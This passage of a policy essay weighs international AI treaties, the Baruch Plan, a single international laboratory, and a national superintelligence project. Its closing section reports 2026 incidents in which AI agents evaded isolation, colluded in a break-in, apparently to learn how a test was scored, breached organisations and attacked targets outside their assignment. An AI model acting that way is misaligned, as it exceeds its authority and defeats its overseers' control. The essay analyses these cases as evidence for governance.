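MIRI admits that governments do not currently have the will to adopt its draft treaty, but replies that political will often appears suddenly, perhaps after a disaster or near miss. Most methods for checking how chips are used still need research, so a government that began this work only after a crisis might not have usable inspections in time. Starting early could also create some of the missing will, because reliable inspections could persuade leaders to sign if they believe in the danger but doubt that a rival would comply.

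The devices that would verify a treaty are much the same as those that enforce export controls, so Beijing could see an American offer of chip tracking as another attempt to hold China back. Early inspections could expose trade secrets without securing limits on AI development in return. Officials might also point to meetings and research grants as progress while companies kept working towards superintelligence.

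These objections apply mainly to opening data centres to foreigners now. They are much weaker against research on inspection methods, domestic chip registers and compulsory incident reports, which would be useful even if no ban followed. Triolo's requirement that companies report incidents, for example, would help governments respond to AI break-ins.

### Countries outside the agreement

An agreement between only the United States and China would leave out enough computing power to undermine the ban. If the two countries have 90% of the world's AI capacity, the remaining 10% is about 2 million H100-equivalents, which together could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about two weeks. No single country has all of that remaining capacity, but a country that stayed outside the agreement could attract companies and researchers who wanted to avoid the ban.

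Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China together could persuade nearly every other country to join. The two countries would offer security and access to computing for permitted uses, and could threaten reluctant governments with economic sanctions. Countries that make chips or chipmaking equipment would have more bargaining power than most, because the agreement could not control the chip supply without them.

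Many governments already say they want stronger control of AI. In September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). Such a declaration is easy to make, and these governments might still refuse to let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

Poorer countries may worry more about being denied the technology. Pakistan's representative warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries and promotes as a way to share AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with a similar complaint by promising access to peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. An AI treaty could offer members cheap use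 of existing models in monitored data centres, which would give them the benefits without supplying chips they could hide.

Other countries might resent a treaty run by the United States and China. MIRI's draft treaty initially gives only those two governments seats on the Executive Council, because more members would slow decisions. The rest would have to accept limits they could not change. China wants the United Nations to have a central role, but Trump rejects international control of AI, so the two governments would first have to agree on who else could take part in decisions.

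## Restricting development to one authorised actor

Governments that want the benefits of superhuman AI without a race could authorise a single developer. In 1946 the United States proposed giving an international body a similar monopoly over dangerous atomic work.

### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946. Most of it came from a report that a group including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had written for the State Department. The group thought inspections alone could not stop countries from making bombs, so it wanted an international authority to take over the dangerous work itself. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the text of Baruch's speech, gives the main terms:

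- An International Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, and manage every plant that made dangerous quantities of bomb material.
- Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives.
- Countries could run research reactors and do other less dangerous work under licence.
- Violators would face swift punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto.
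- The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working.

Baruch argued that a monopoly would make inspection easier. If only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, anyone else's plant would be "an unambiguous danger signal". A government would break the rule merely by possessing an enrichment plant, so inspectors would not have to work out what it was for (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Baruch also wanted the Authority to lead the world in atomic research, because otherwise it might not recognise dangerous work elsewhere.

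He worried that a country might seize one of the Authority's plants. He estimated that it could then build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Oppenheimer's group proposed spreading the plants among several countries so that no single country would have them all if the system collapsed.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded five days later by proposing a treaty that would ban atomic weapons first and leave verification until later. Countries would destroy their bombs within three months and punish violators under their own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. Only the United States had bombs, so it would have had to disarm before it could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

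The American plan was just as lopsided. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that it would have begun with a survey of Soviet resources and required little of the United States until later. Washington could have learned where the Soviet uranium was and then abandoned the process, an option they call a "hidden U.S. veto".

In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. A month later, with Stalin's approval, he proposed permanent international inspections, but within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto. The Commission endorsed Baruch's proposals in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but they went no further because the Soviet Union could block them in the Security Council.

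Better drafting probably would not have saved the plan. The historian David Holloway notes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its policies without outside control. The Americans relied on the bomb to deter the Soviet army in Europe, and many officials expected the United States to be the only country with the bomb for years.

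The two sides argued most about the veto, though it may have been the least important issue. Critics said at the time that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with or without the Security Council's agreement.

ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* concludes from the plan's failure that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would benefit humanity. The order of the steps was also a problem, and would be again for AI. China would not want to reveal where its chips were before American companies had handed over their best models, and the US government would want China to go first.

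AI would also be harder to hand over than atomic energy was in 1946. Governments controlled nearly all atomic work then, whereas private companies develop most AI and sell it around the world. Zaidi and Dafoe add that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can survive an attack and strike back, but that better AI has no obvious point at which it stops being useful. A country might therefore give up more by surrendering a lead in AI than by surrendering one in nuclear weapons.

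### A single international laboratory

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the closest modern equivalent of Baruch's Authority. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, but the paper also uses the term for more powerful systems.) MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Everyone else would have to keep training runs below a limit. The paper suggests 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling MIRI later chose. Member states would make cloud companies refuse larger runs, and would deny chips to countries that stayed outside MAGIC or broke its rules.

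MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and look for designs that researchers could prove safe. It would then make the models more capable in small steps, stopping whenever it could not prove that the next one was safe. Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific discoveries such as new medical treatments.

Hausenloy and his co-authors acknowledge that they have little evidence that the safer designs would work, and that one laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many. They don't address whether governments would agree to the ban or what rules would enforce it, so their proposal describes how a sole developer might behave but provides no evidence that anyone could stop its competitors.

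The 1946 plan also relied on an unproven technical solution, "denatured" nuclear fuel that supposedly could not be used in weapons. The Authority would have supplied this fuel to countries, but it turned out to be impossible to make. MAGIC is more cautious, because it would stop development if the safer designs failed. Its members would then have to decide how long to keep funding a laboratory that was not allowed to build anything.

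*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti and others, puts more emphasis on the ban. It aims to prevent the development of superintelligence for at least 20 years, with countries coordinating the response rather than one state imposing it. The plan includes a joint international laboratory, but countries would first have to halt dangerous development at home. An advantage of this order is that governments would find out whether they could enforce a ban before they built anything worth stealing.

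The research organisation Forethought also tentatively favours an international project. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* compares Forethought's preferred version with alternatives, including a global project led by the United Nations. The preferred version would be easier to set up than a UN-led project, need fewer concessions to authoritarian governments, and be less likely to get stuck in the Security Council. But it would have less legitimacy and be less likely to include China. If China were left out, it would have little reason to treat the project differently from an American one.

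### An American project, and why it might defeat itself

Others want the United States to build superintelligence itself. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI before anyone else.

Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, consider how such a programme could work. They spent a year on the question and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces soldiers. They argue that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, so America has no secure lead to defend. They want a new data centre designed for security from the start, strong oversight, and intelligence operations that disrupt similar projects abroad.

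The United States would then be enforcing a monopoly that no other country had accepted. It would have no right to inspect Chinese data centres and would have to rely on spying, export controls and sabotage. China could respond with sabotage of its own, as the theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction predicts.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reasons for racing are also reasons not to. For the sake of argument, they grant two assumptions that supporters of a race make. The first is that superintelligence would give the country that built it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments know this and act rationally to protect themselves. Three dangers follow:

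1. **War.** A decisive advantage would have to overcome even nuclear deterrence. A rival that expected this could decide to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps hoping that a limited strike would not lead to nuclear war.
2. **Loss of control.** If AI improved gradually, other countries could keep up, so the advantage would be decisive only if it improved very fast. Developers would then have the least time to learn how to control it.
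3. **Tyranny at home.** The few people in charge of a system that could defeat foreign armies could also use it to overthrow their own government.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid the danger of war. China might not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might conceal its progress, but the project would probably be too large to hide. Or China might expect to win and see no need to attack, but then the race would be so close that neither side could risk slowing down for safety.

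Better security would not solve the problem either. The project gives America a lead only if spies can't steal the research, but in that case China has a stronger reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also predicts that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

This is a strong argument against assuming that a race would make America safe, but it does not show that America should hold back if China will not. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example. Suppose American leaders think there is a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider Chinese domination as bad as extinction, building is the smaller risk. They should hold back only if building would raise the chance of some equally bad outcome, such as nuclear war, by more than ten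 percentage points.

Katzke and Futerman propose that both countries hold back under an agreement that each can verify. In their model, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. (The paper's table swaps the last two scores, but its explanation makes sense only with the scores given here.) Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. The expected score is 10*p* for holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) for racing, so a government should hold back whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. Even poor inspections could give it that much confidence.

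That result depends heavily on the scores. In the earlier example with a 10% chance of disaster, the United States had to be about 88% sure that China would comply. The main difference is that a country in Katzke and Futerman's model loses very little by being left behind, scoring 0 instead of the 1 it would have scored in a race. Leaders who care far more than this about avoiding Chinese domination would need much better inspections.

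### Keeping everyone else out

A sole-developer rule needs almost all the same enforcement as a total ban. Inspectors would still have to track chips, check declared data centres and search for hidden ones, and governments would still have to respond to violations. Authorising one site would not make secret sites elsewhere easier to find.

Authorising one developer could even make violations easier. If that developer had a million H100-equivalents and 1% of them went missing, whoever had those 10,000 chips could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP within days. Inspectors would therefore have to count the chips at the authorised site as carefully as anywhere else.

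The developer's research would be a bigger problem for enforcement. Under a total ban, governments could also restrict research that reduces the compute needed for dangerous AI, but a sole developer would continue that research. If its methods leaked, a violator could use a smaller hidden site, so the developer's progress would make the rule harder to enforce.

A sole developer would help enforcement in other respects. It could offer legal, well-paid jobs to many of the researchers that a secret programme would need. It would also understand the technology well enough to tell inspectors what to look for, as Baruch said of his Authority.

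A sole-developer rule might also reduce the temptation to cheat. Anyone who broke it would still have to catch up with the authorised developer, whereas breaking a total ban could make them the only owner of superhuman AI. In the earlier example, it would take a 91% chance of being stopped to deter a government that stood to gain $1 trillion and lose $100 billion. If the authorised developer's lead reduced the possible gain to $100 billion, a 50% chance would be enough.

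But this works only if other countries trust the developer. A government that expects the authorised project to dominate it has more reason to build its own system. China might accept second place to a body it helped to run, but probably not to the Pentagon.

### Keeping the system in

Copying a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so the owner may never notice the theft. Someone could send a model with a trillion weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours. If the developer limited all outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, the transfer would take 23 days, and guards would have a much better chance of noticing it. But an employee could still carry the weights out of the building on a drive.

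Harris and Harris, citing people inside the laboratories, report that foreign governments were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher mentioned a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab". The sources are anonymous, and none of the public cases Harris and Harris cite is a proven theft of a leading model's weights. Those cases include a Google engineer who took trade secrets to Chinese companies, and Chinese hackers who obtained a Microsoft key that gave them access to customers' data. They are good evidence that China tries to steal valuable technology and sometimes succeeds, but weaker evidence that it already has the best American models.

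*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. It concluded that nobody could yet reach that level. Companies have improved their security since then, but no outside test has shown that any of them could keep out a determined great power.

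MAGIC would isolate its computers from the internet, divide its staff into separate groups and monitor their private lives. Hausenloy and his co-authors cite the Manhattan Project as proof that a large project can keep a secret, but Soviet spies copied its bomb design. Katzke and Futerman say that very strict security could put off talented researchers, and that moving everything to one protected site would make the project easier to destroy in a single attack.

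The nationality of the staff would be a problem for any sole developer. An international laboratory would have to employ people from countries that spy on one another. A purely American laboratory could exclude foreigners, but Harris and Harris say that Chinese nationals make up a large fraction of the leading researchers at American laboratories.

The defences would also have to last as long as the monopoly. If the chance of theft were 10% each year, independent from year to year, the chance of at least one theft within ten years would be 65%. To keep the ten-year chance below 5%, the developer would have to hold the yearly risk to about 0.5%. A total ban would be safer in this respect, because there would be no new systems to steal.

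A thief would still need a large number of chips to run many copies of the stolen model, so chip controls would be useful even after a theft. They would not help against a country that already had large data centres.

### Holding the developer to its mandate

While the authorised system is still being built, other countries can refuse to supply chips, cut off the power or bomb the site. Once a superhuman system exists and obeys its operators, those threats may no longer work. A promise by the developer to share the benefits could then be impossible to enforce, so any real control over the developer has to operate before the system is finished.

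An international body could, for example, require its members' permission for each larger training run. A great power that liked where the project was heading could veto any vote to stop it, so the work would have to stop automatically unless members voted to continue, as with the sanctions relief in the 2015 agreement with Iran. However, any member with a veto could then hold up the project to extract unrelated concessions.

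The host country could also take over the site. Hausenloy and his co-authors suggest a neutral host such as Singapore, but it could hardly defend the laboratory against a great power. Spreading the work among several countries, as Oppenheimer's group proposed for atomic plants, would help less with AI, because a country that seized one site might get a complete copy of the system rather than just a share of the total capacity.

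*Taking control* (2023), which also recommends MAGIC, proposes making the laboratory responsible for preventing others from developing advanced AI illegally. This would be a mistake, because the organisation that owned the only advanced AI would also decide whom to investigate, and it would have an interest in accusing its competitors. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants but does not operate them, and an AI treaty could separate the two jobs in the same way.

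A national project would be harder for outsiders to restrain, and perhaps for the country's own citizens too. Katzke and Futerman think a coup would become far more likely, because a few officials or executives would control something more powerful than the army. They suggest the system would need to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders, much as soldiers should refuse illegal commands. Nobody has shown how to build such a system reliably, and a project working fast and in secret would be poorly suited to attempting it.

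Harris and Harris share the concern and want something similar to the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use superintelligence unchecked. That model is not very reassuring, because an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent.

The third possibility is a private company with an exclusive licence. A government could inspect the company, fine it or withdraw its licence, and so would have more control over it than most governments have over their own security services. But foreigners would have no say, and the government could take over the company as soon as its technology became decisive, so the company's monopoly would probably become a national one.

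| Sole developer | Would rivals accept the rule? | Main security weakness | Who could restrain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International body | Most likely, if they share control | Staff and officials from rival countries | Member states, if they can stop the work early |
| One state | Only under pressure | A prime target for foreign spies and attacks | Its own courts and legislature, if they know enough |
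| One company | Only under pressure | The weakest defences, unless its government helps | Its government, which might prefer to take it over |

### Controlling the system itself

Even a trustworthy developer with perfect security might be unable to control the AI it built. Harris and Harris, who want the United States to build superintelligence, acknowledge that controlling it may be impossible and that this possibility should be a huge factor in national strategy.

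In 2026, AI companies had trouble keeping systems much weaker than superhuman AI within their instructions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) examines the July break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test of hacking skills. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, were supposed to be isolated from one another but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

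Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). In September, OpenAI shelved the release of a new model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026).

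Britain's AI Security Institute measured this kind of behaviour in simulations. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), an early version of OpenAI's latest model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's previous model. The institute had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, so the figures do not show how often the released model would do this.

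These incidents show that capable AI systems sometimes exceed their authority, that they can do so together, and that leading companies have failed to contain them, but not that the systems wanted power or would resist being shut down. Several happened in tests where the models were asked to hack something, which is when a break-in is most expected. The companies also have not said how many similar tests went as planned, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate.

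The incidents are even weaker evidence about superhuman AI. Researchers might find better methods of control before anyone builds it, but a more capable system might hide behaviour that investigators were able to reconstruct from the records in 2026. A developer that has not yet contained today's agents has no good reason to be confident that it can contain much stronger ones, though these cases do not show that control is impossible.

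After such a failure, a sole developer could stop for as long as it needed without a competitor overtaking it. But it would also have fewer outsiders to warn it. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). If agents misbehaved inside a sealed laboratory, there might be no outside victim to report it.
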